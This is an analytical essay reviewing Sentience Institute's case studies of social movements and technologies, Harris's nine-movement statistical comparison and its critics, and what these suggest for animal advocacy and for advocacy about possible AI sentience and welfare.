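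Harris suggests that modest improvements may have distracted reformers from more basic political questions, and that a movement built on litigation, or perhaps on any single strategy, is fragile. Good evidence supports the claim about fragility. Federal grants for prisoners' lawyers became more restricted in the mid-1970s, and two important legal services ran out of money around 1978. The justices were losing interest at about the same time. In 1996 Congress made it much harder for prisoners to sue, and the number of lawsuits fell.

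The retreat may have started earlier than Harris thinks. In 1977, the Supreme Court let North Carolina ban a prisoners' union's meetings and stop inmates from recruiting members, but Harris lists the ruling as a victory for prisoners.

There is less evidence for the claim about distraction. Crime was rising and the war on drugs was under way, so the prison population would probably have grown whatever the reformers did. Animal advocates should still take the pattern seriously, because they could win better conditions for each hen while the number of hens keeps growing.

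### Fair Trade and the large companies

Fair Trade organisations ask shoppers in rich countries to buy goods from poor producers on better terms than the ordinary market offers. Harris examined whether this had worked and found that the movement was well known but still small. In France, recognition of Fair Trade rose from 9% of people in 2000 to 81% in 2007, but by then its certified coffee had only 7% of the French market. Worldwide sales of certified goods grew from €0.8 billion in 2004 to €9.8 billion in 2018, but sales in Britain, the largest market, stopped growing after 2013.

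Harris describes the 2018 Fair Trade figure as less than 1% of world trade and concludes that the movement has not gone very far towards its ultimate goals. The share was closer to 0.05%. But world trade includes oil, cars and machinery, so this is a harsh standard for a movement that mostly sells food.

The most useful lesson from the Fair Trade study is that selling through ordinary shops seems to have helped the movement grow. Until the late 1980s it sold mainly handicrafts, through charities and its own "world shops", and growth was slowing. In 1988 Dutch activists and Mexican coffee growers created a label that ordinary shops could use, and within two years 89% of Dutch supermarkets stocked the coffee. Harris considers other explanations, such as rising incomes and a wider fashion for ethical shopping, but thinks the change of strategy played an important part. Later income figures also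 support this view. The World Fair Trade Organization, which represents the older approach, had an income of about €0.9 million in both 2008 and 2018, while the income of Fairtrade International, which runs the main labelling scheme, rose from €6.4 million to €21.4 million.

Fair Trade compromised on its standards as it grew. After activists threatened Starbucks with a boycott, the US certifier approved the company in 2000, although only 1% of its coffee met the standard and the certifier had informally required 5%. The share later rose above 10%, so the concession brought farmers more sales. In 2011 the certifier left the international system, apparently because it wanted lower standards to suit large American companies. Other businesses chose rival labels such as Rainforest Alliance, which sets no minimum price and now covers more sales than Fair Trade.

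Harris therefore suggests that animal advocates keep the number of labels small and prefer yes-or-no labels, such as "contains no animal ingredients", to those that grade welfare. A simple rule should be harder for companies to weaken. Fair Trade's history only partly supports this, because its own label was close to yes-or-no and its standards slipped anyway.

The worry that large companies might leave was confirmed in 2020, when Nestlé dropped Fairtrade certification from KitKat in Britain and switched to Rainforest Alliance. In *Reflections from Rink on the "Fair Trade Experiment"*, the co-founder of Equal Exchange, the first US Fair Trade company, explains that the company no longer works under the Fair Trade banner either, because its real aim was always to change the system.

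Sales may also be too narrow a measure of the movement's influence. In *Fair Trade*, the historian Peter van Dam argues that it played a pivotal part in the broad acceptance of corporate social responsibility and fuelled recent debates about laws on workers' rights. If he is right, the movement's greatest effect may have been on institutions, even though its day-to-day work was asking people to change what they bought.

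### Nuclear power, modified crops and biofuels

The technology studies offer lessons for clean meat, now more commonly called cultivated meat. *What Can Nuclear Power Teach us about the Institutional Adoption of Clean meat?* (Mohorčich, 2017) starts by comparing France with the US. France raised nuclear power's share of its electricity from 4% in 1970 to 75% by 1990, while the US share never passed 21%.

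When the price of oil quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, responded with a plan for 80 reactors, and France eventually built 59. Richard Nixon wanted 1,000 by the end of the century, but the United States never had more than 112 in operation. Mohorčich gives two main reasons for the difference. France had little oil or coal of its own, so imports met three quarters of its energy needs, compared with about a third in the United States. France also had a centralised government that could ignore local protest, whereas American opponents had many more ways to block a plant, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island seemed to prove them right.

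Because of the first reason, Mohorčich advises starting in countries that import most of their meat, such as Singapore. Mohorčich also advises making animal products harder and more expensive to produce. After California's rules on hen housing took effect, egg production there was about 35% lower than it would otherwise have been, and prices were about 22% higher. Mohorčich stresses that higher prices help a substitute only if it is ready. In March 2025, bird flu pushed the average US price of a dozen eggs to a record of more than $6, but no substitute was cheap and plentiful enough to take much of the market.

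In *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us...?*, Mohorčich (2018) turned to food. The version in *Appetite*, by Mohorčich and Anthis, reports that the area planted with genetically modified crops grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999, much of it in the United States. Over the same three years, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. The European Union still allows farmers to grow only one such crop, a type of maize.

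Mohorčich and Anthis put much of the blame on Monsanto, the American company that dominated the business. It shipped unlabelled modified crops to Europe, although people in the food industry had warned it not to. Monsanto was also unlucky. Five days after European regulators approved its soybeans in March 1996, news broke that people in Britain had died from mad cow disease, and Europeans lost faith in regulators generally.

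Americans were calmer, but the outcome in the United States depended on who bought the crop. Genetically modified maize and soya spread because most of the harvest went into animal feed and processed food, but modified potatoes disappeared after restaurant chains told farmers that they feared campaigns against their chips. Mohorčich and Anthis argue that activists do best where buyers can put pressure on sellers.

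They also advise companies to promote a new food's benefits rather than keep answering fears. Their example is the British firm Zeneca, whose tomato paste, proudly labelled as genetically altered, outsold its rivals in the summer of 1996. The example is less persuasive in the longer run, because the public turned against genetically modified food and supermarkets had dropped the paste by 1999, despite Zeneca's openness and good marketing.

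The more basic problem for biofuels was cost. *What Can Biofuel Commercialization Teach us about Scale, Failure, and Success in Biotechnology?* (Mohorčich, 2019) focuses mostly on KiOR, an American company that tried to turn wood chips into fuel. KiOR needed more than 60 gallons of fuel from each ton of dry wood, and told investors to expect 67. Its science director reported in late 2008 that tests had never produced more than 30. Managers shut out employees who criticised the method, investors pressed for speed, and KiOR went bankrupt in 2014.

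Mohorčich recommends changing methods that fail and starting with expensive products in small volumes, as the biofuel firm Amyris did when it turned to cosmetics ingredients. Amyris became a weaker example when it filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Another of the four companies, the biodiesel producer REG, did well enough for the oil company Chevron to buy it in 2022.

Good management, such as hiring enough engineers, might not have saved the industry, because companies couldn't control the price of oil. Physics Today's *Whatever happened to cellulosic ethanol?* (2022) attributes the failure of this fuel, made from inedible plant matter, to immature technology, falling oil prices, overoptimistic investors and uncertain regulation. In 2007 Congress planned for 16 billion gallons of it in 2022, but the government ended up requiring only 630 million.

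### Cultivated meat since the studies

Mohorčich's case for Singapore has held up well. In December 2020, three years after the nuclear study, Singapore became the first country to approve the sale of cultivated meat when it cleared a chicken product from the American company Eat Just. The motive was close to the one Mohorčich had described. Singapore imports more than 90% of its food, and in 2019 it had set a target of producing much more of it at home.

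But approval has not led to wide adoption. When cultivated chicken went on sale at a Singapore butcher's shop in 2024, it made up only 3% of the product, and the rest was mostly plant protein. France's reactors, by contrast, used a technology that already worked at full scale.

The United States allowed sales of cultivated meat in June 2023, and resistance there took a different form from the European opposition to genetically modified crops. Florida and Alabama banned cultivated meat in 2024. Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Indiana and Texas followed in 2025, though the bans in Indiana and Texas are temporary and run into 2027. Italy had banned it in late 2023, before the European Union had approved any cultivated meat.

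Politicians in these places mostly presented the bans as a defence of farmers and traditional food. Mohorčich and Anthis noticed in 2019 that ranchers, rather than consumer groups, were leading the opposition, but doubted that this difference from modified crops was as clear as it seemed. The difference has mattered a great deal so far. Advice on marketing and openness is of limited use against a livestock industry that can get a competitor's product banned.

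Italy also doesn't fit the lesson from nuclear power well. It imports a large share of its beef, so by that reasoning it should have been a promising market. Singapore seems to differ in having both heavy imports and hardly any livestock farmers to object.

Cultivated meat was still legal in most US states in 2026, so cost remained the larger obstacle, as it had been for biofuels. Believer Meats built a very large cultivated meat plant in North Carolina and shut down in late 2025, soon after winning approval to sell its chicken. The Australian company Vow has followed Mohorčich's advice more closely, selling small amounts of cultivated quail to restaurants as a luxury. Such sales may keep a company in business, but they replace very few farmed animals.

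## The comparison across movements and its advice for animal and AI advocates

Each case study has its own list of strategic implications, and some of these implications conflict. To combine the lists, the institute keeps a running summary of the arguments on disputed questions, and in 2021 Harris scored and compared the movements.

### The "Foundational Questions" summary

Sentience Institute published its *Summary of Evidence for Foundational Questions in Effective Animal Advocacy* in June 2017 and has added to it since. In *What We Can Do in 2018 with Your Support*, Kelly Anthis (2017) called it the institute's most important contribution. The summary covers more than a dozen disputes among animal advocates, such as whether confrontation helps, and lists the evidence on each side, including experiments, marketing research and anecdotes.

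The case studies supply many of the entries. European campaigns against genetically modified food count as evidence that reforms build momentum, because retailers and regulators kept making concessions in the 1990s while public opposition kept growing. The British antislavery movement counts as evidence against confrontation, because its supporters held no public demonstrations until the public broadly backed their specific goal. The same movement doesn't favour either side on whether to approach influential people or the general public, because it recruited elite Anglicans and also organised mass petitions.

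The institute reports a clear majority view among researchers on only three of the questions. Most favour changing institutions over changing individuals, think welfare reforms build more momentum than complacency, and prefer arguments about animals to arguments about health or the environment. The summary gives no numerical weights, so readers can't tell how much history contributed to these views. On momentum, it lists historical cases alongside other kinds of evidence, such as 1,617 social media comments on companies' welfare announcements, only three of which explicitly said the reforms were enough. But in a 2017 poll, 75% of US adults said the animal products they bought usually came from humanely treated animals, so many people may be complacent with or without reforms.

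### Nine movements and 43 measures

Harris's 2021 comparison covered the institute's own five movements and two that Animal Charity Evaluators had studied, children's rights and environmentalism. Harris scored the British and American antislavery movements separately, as well as the American and European campaigns against the death penalty, for a total of nine cases. Harris also drew on other researchers' studies of slavery and climate change.

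The comparison uses 43 measures. The main one, success, is the average of up to four scores out of five: change in institutions, change in individual behaviour, change in public opinion, and acceptance by the institutions a movement targeted. Others record Harris's rough impression of how each movement divided its resources among tactics. The table gives some of the scores.

| Movement | Success (1–5) | Education and persuasion (% of resources) | Corporate campaigns (%) | Lobbying and voter mobilisation (%) | Early lead by professionals (1–5) |
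|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antislavery, UK | 4.4 | 35 | 5 | 30 | 4 |
| Antislavery, US | 4.1 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Anti-death-penalty, Europe | 4.0 | 45 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Children's rights | 4.0 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 3.5 |
| Environmentalism, US | 3.1 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 3.5 |
| Prisoners' rights, US | 2.5 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Fair Trade | 2.3 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Anti-death-penalty, US | 2.0 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 3 |
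| Anti-abortion, US | 1.9 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 2 |

Harris then used Spearman's rank correlation to look for pairs of measures that rise and fall together. This method ranks the movements on each of two measures and compares the rankings. If *d* is the difference between a movement's two ranks and *n* is the number of movements, the coefficient is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*³ − *n*), adjusted for ties. It is +1 if the rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

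Harris called a correlation significant if *p* was below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would occur less than one time in twenty if the two measures were unrelated. With nine movements, this requires a coefficient of roughly 0.7 or more, positive or negative. Harris reports four significant correlations. More successful movements tended to spend more on education and persuasion and less on corporate campaigns. Movements with greater changes in individual behaviour also tended to have greater changes in institutions and in public opinion. The two behaviour correlations are based on only six movements, because Harris did not score behaviour for the three concerned with prisoners and executions.

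The number of possible comparisons is a serious problem. The 43 measures make 903 pairs, and testing them all at this threshold would produce about 45 significant results by chance even if no two measures were related. Harris didn't test every pair, but gave no count of those tested. Michael St. Jules, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a correction for even 40 tests would probably leave nothing significant. With nine movements, a coefficient would have to be about 0.9 to stay significant after a standard correction. Harris replied that researchers don't usually make such corrections in exploratory work like this. That is a fair defence of looking for patterns, but patterns found this way need testing on new cases, which nobody has done.

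The statistical significance of the two correlations with success also depends on one movement, American antislavery. On Harris's scores, the correlations are about 0.70 for education and −0.70 for corporate campaigns, right at the threshold. Without antislavery, they shrink to about 0.66 and −0.66, and neither is significant. The 

movement is an awkward case to rely on because Harris acknowledges that its eventual victory owed a great deal to the Civil War, and elsewhere uses its long campaign of moral persuasion as an example of failure.

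Harris also did all the scoring alone, knowing how each movement had turned out. Someone who knows that a campaign won may remember its methods more favourably, and this bias could easily affect an impression of how a movement divided its money over fifty years. Almost any scorer would know how the fight against slavery ended, but a second person could at least have scored the movements too, to check how far two readers agree.

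Harris acknowledges most of these limits and calls the comparison "only one input". Harris was right not to treat a missing correlation as evidence that two things are unrelated, since a comparison of nine cases would miss many real effects. But Harris also reports leaving out some significant correlations that seemed misleading, which gives Harris's existing beliefs more influence over the remaining results. The scores are best read as one well-informed person's impressions in numerical form.

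### Less persuasion about diet, more legislation

Most of the advice rests simply on claims that recur in several of the case studies. In 2016 the largest US farmed animal groups spent 46% of their resources on public opinion and individual diets and only 7% on policy and law. Harris recommends shifting some of these resources towards legislation and other institutional tactics. Well-known Fair Trade labels changed shopping habits only a little, and few people joined the American boycott of slave-made goods. In contrast, direct lobbying has sometimes decided closely fought votes, and laws have changed behaviour and opinion as well as reflecting them. Harris's scores give weaker support, because the correlation between lobbying and success, about 0.62, isn't statistically significant.

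The environmentalism study has the best counterexample. Campaigns by the US government and others persuaded the vast majority of Americans, including people with little interest in environmentalism, to recycle at least occasionally. But recycling is an easy habit, and it usually depends on a local authority or company collecting the material, so its adoption is partly an institutional success.

Harris also raises the possibility of moral licensing, in which people who have done one good thing feel freer to skip another. For example, someone who recycles might do less for the environment in other ways. But Harris cites evidence from Fair Trade that people who buy ethically are more likely to take part in other activism, and suggests that licensing may mostly affect what people consume. This evidence could equally mean that people inclined to activism also shop ethically.

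Harris therefore still sees a role for persuading people to change their diets, as a way to recruit them. Groups could contact people who complete a vegan pledge and involve them in institutional campaigns. They could also aim their outreach at mainstream consumers rather than people who are already nearly vegan.

Harris also warns against letting small victories distract a movement from larger trends. Rapid growth in insect farming, for example, could cause enough suffering to outweigh all the welfare gains the movement has won so far.

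### Caution about corporate campaigns

Harris advises animal groups to try a wider range of institutional tactics, partly because the more successful movements spent little on corporate campaigns. Harris acknowledges in a footnote that this evidence is in some tension with the institute's general preference for institutional tactics, since corporate campaigns are among the most common of them.

The comparison is also a poor guide to what corporate campaigns can do. The movements against slavery and the beating of children won mostly through legislatures, and no company could have abolished either practice. St. Jules suggested that the older movements in the sample may have used fewer corporate tactics because companies mattered less at the time. He added that a company that has already committed to a reform has less reason to fight a law requiring it, and may even support one that binds its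 competitors. Harris agreed, and reported becoming only a little more doubtful about corporate campaigns because of the correlation.

The case for using a variety of tactics is stronger. Harris expects each tactic to have some easy early victories. For instance, companies seem more willing to drop a product that brings in little of their profit, and legislatures seem more willing to ban a practice that is already rare in their area. The prisoners' rights and anti-death-penalty movements also suffered when they relied too heavily on the courts.

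### Public opinion and attention

Harris's most disputed advice is about how much advocates should focus on the public. Legislatures have often acted without majority support, and changing public opinion is expensive, so Harris suggests that advocates sometimes appeal directly to decision-makers. Harris also suggests putting less effort into issue salience, or how much public attention an issue receives, because attention can make a law harder to pass.

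The first suggestion is safer where voters can't easily call a referendum. It is also safer on technical matters such as food labelling, because politicians listen to the public more on moral questions. Harris gives a ban on factory farming as an example of a moral question, so the advice applies least to one of the movement's largest goals.

James Ozden, who was working with the British protest group Animal Rebellion, replied to Harris that he worried a movement might win the technical battles and then struggle to ban factory farming without public support. His research suggested that the climate group Extinction Rebellion had shifted public opinion considerably for about £500,000. He also asked how the advice to seek less attention fitted with Harris's finding that media coverage can encourage institutional change, noting that a single Animal Rebellion action had received more than 150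 media mentions.

Harris guessed that the larger steps were possible without prior public support, because opinion tends to move towards a policy once it is in force. But Harris accepted that a radical law could provoke a damaging backlash if the movement wasn't ready to defend it, and saw a case for starting with less important or more technical issues. Harris found the figures on Extinction Rebellion impressive, while noting that concern had already been rising and that changes in attitude usually fade. Harris also replied that media coverage can help or harm, depending on its content. Ozden (2021) later argued in *A case for nonviolent protest* that protest influences opinion and policy, and that effective altruists had neglected it.

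Both sides could be right, but about different policies. Political scientists have often found that governments follow public opinion more closely on issues that attract attention, so attention should help popular proposals and hurt unpopular ones. Campaigns against cages probably gain from publicity, since US voters have repeatedly voted for animal welfare reforms. A campaign to ban slaughterhouses probably doesn't, because few Americans support a ban once they have heard both sides. Harris suggested something similar, that attention does the most harm to unpopular policies, but found no direct evidence for it.

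A quiet approach also favours whoever has better access to politicians. Another commenter, Saulius, objected that the animal farming industry is better placed than its critics to push through unpopular policies unnoticed. Harris conceded that this might generally be true at present.

### Professionals first for artificial sentience

Harris's synthesis also covers advocacy for future sentient beings, including any AI systems that can suffer. It recommends that advocates first build a credible, professional movement and involve the wider public later. Many of the issues will be technical, so officials may not pay much attention to public opinion on them.

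The evidence comes from comparisons within and between movements. Early in the twentieth century, American campaigners against the death penalty started with grassroots efforts in the states, and several of the resulting bans didn't last. The more recent American campaign for a moratorium on executions began with European political institutions, the American Bar Association and Supreme Court justices, and only later added grassroots groups. Harris considers this campaign fairly successful.

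Harris contrasts the well-connected British antislavery committee with the later American Anti-Slavery Society, which recruited members quickly but won little until it changed its approach. Harris describes the British committee as led by MPs, but most of its founders were Quakers, who could not sit in Parliament at the time. The committee also turned to the public almost at once, and about a hundred petitions reached Parliament within roughly a year of its first meeting. The British example therefore supports finding respectable allies early, but gives little reason to put off a public campaign for years.

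Harris scored the movements on professional leadership (last column of the table). The scores' correlation with success is about 0.55, which isn't statistically significant, and American antislavery did well despite a low score. Causation may also run the other way, since lawyers and officials may prefer to join campaigns that already look likely to win.

### How closely the past movements resemble AI

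The criteria Harris uses to choose movements for study give mixed results for AI. Advocates for AI systems would be allies, as in the farmed animal movement. They would have few resources and would be seeking something unprecedented. People use chatbots every day, so the practice is at least as ordinary as buying coffee.

It isn't clear who AI advocacy would benefit. Nobody knows whether any AI system can feel anything, whereas few people seriously doubt that a pig can. Even if some systems can, the being that matters morally might be the trained model, one running copy of it or a single conversation. Among the case studies, the anti-abortion movement is the closest match on this point, since its opponents dispute the moral status of those it wants to protect. That movement had barely changed public opinion after decades of persuasion.

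Unlike farmed animals, AI systems can also speak. A chatbot could plead its own case to millions of people, and some would find this moving. But its words are weak evidence of what it feels, because it learned to write from human text, which is full of descriptions of feelings. Readers of Olaudah Equiano's account of slavery, by contrast, had every reason to think he had felt what he described.

AI companies can train a model to deny having feelings, to claim them or to express uncertainty. None of the case studies involves a target with this much control over what the movement's beneficiaries say about themselves. This control gives advocates a reason to press for outside researchers to have access to models, and for companies to disclose how they train models to talk about their own nature.

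Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and these companies can change how they treat the systems without waiting for legislation. Harris's doubts about corporate campaigns therefore apply less to AI, but the weakening of Fair Trade's standards is still a useful warning.

### Surveys on digital minds and the first AI welfare campaigns

The institute has published no historical case studies since 2021 and now mostly surveys people about how they see digital minds, its term for AI systems that have, or seem to have, mental faculties. Its main project is the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey of US adults, which it first ran in 2021. In 2023, one in five respondents believed some AI systems were already sentient. While 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, 69% supported a ban on developing it.

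These surveys can establish where the American public stands before a large campaign begins, which the case studies couldn't. The answers are as hard to interpret as those on slaughterhouses, since most people have had little reason to think about the subject. Taken at face value, they suggest that Americans would rather prevent sentient AI than grant it rights. A campaign that drew attention to the issue might strengthen the case for a ban more than for protection, which fits Harris's advice to wait before involving the public.

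AI welfare advocacy has so far mostly taken the professional route. In November 2024, philosophers and AI researchers including Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and David Chalmers published *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which urged companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. Long leads Eleos AI Research, a small nonprofit that works on AI welfare. The AI company Anthropic hired Kyle Fish, another contributor to the report, and announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it allowed some of its Claude models to end persistently abusive conversations. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude that treats the model's moral status as an open question.

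There is little sign that anyone chose this route because of Harris's advice. The field grew out of academic philosophy and the AI companies themselves, so its first advocates were bound to be professionals. Its gains are voluntary measures that companies can withdraw. Some of the experts work for the companies whose conduct is at issue, which gives them influence but may make it harder to criticise their employers.

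Public debate has also begun already. In 2025 a small group called the United Foundation of AI Rights began campaigning openly, naming chatbots among its members. That August, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, and called work on model welfare premature and dangerous.

Idaho passed a law against granting legal personhood to AI or animals in 2022, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. Future legislatures could repeal these laws, but advocates who spend years building their credentials before going public may first have to undo laws that passed with hardly any opposition.
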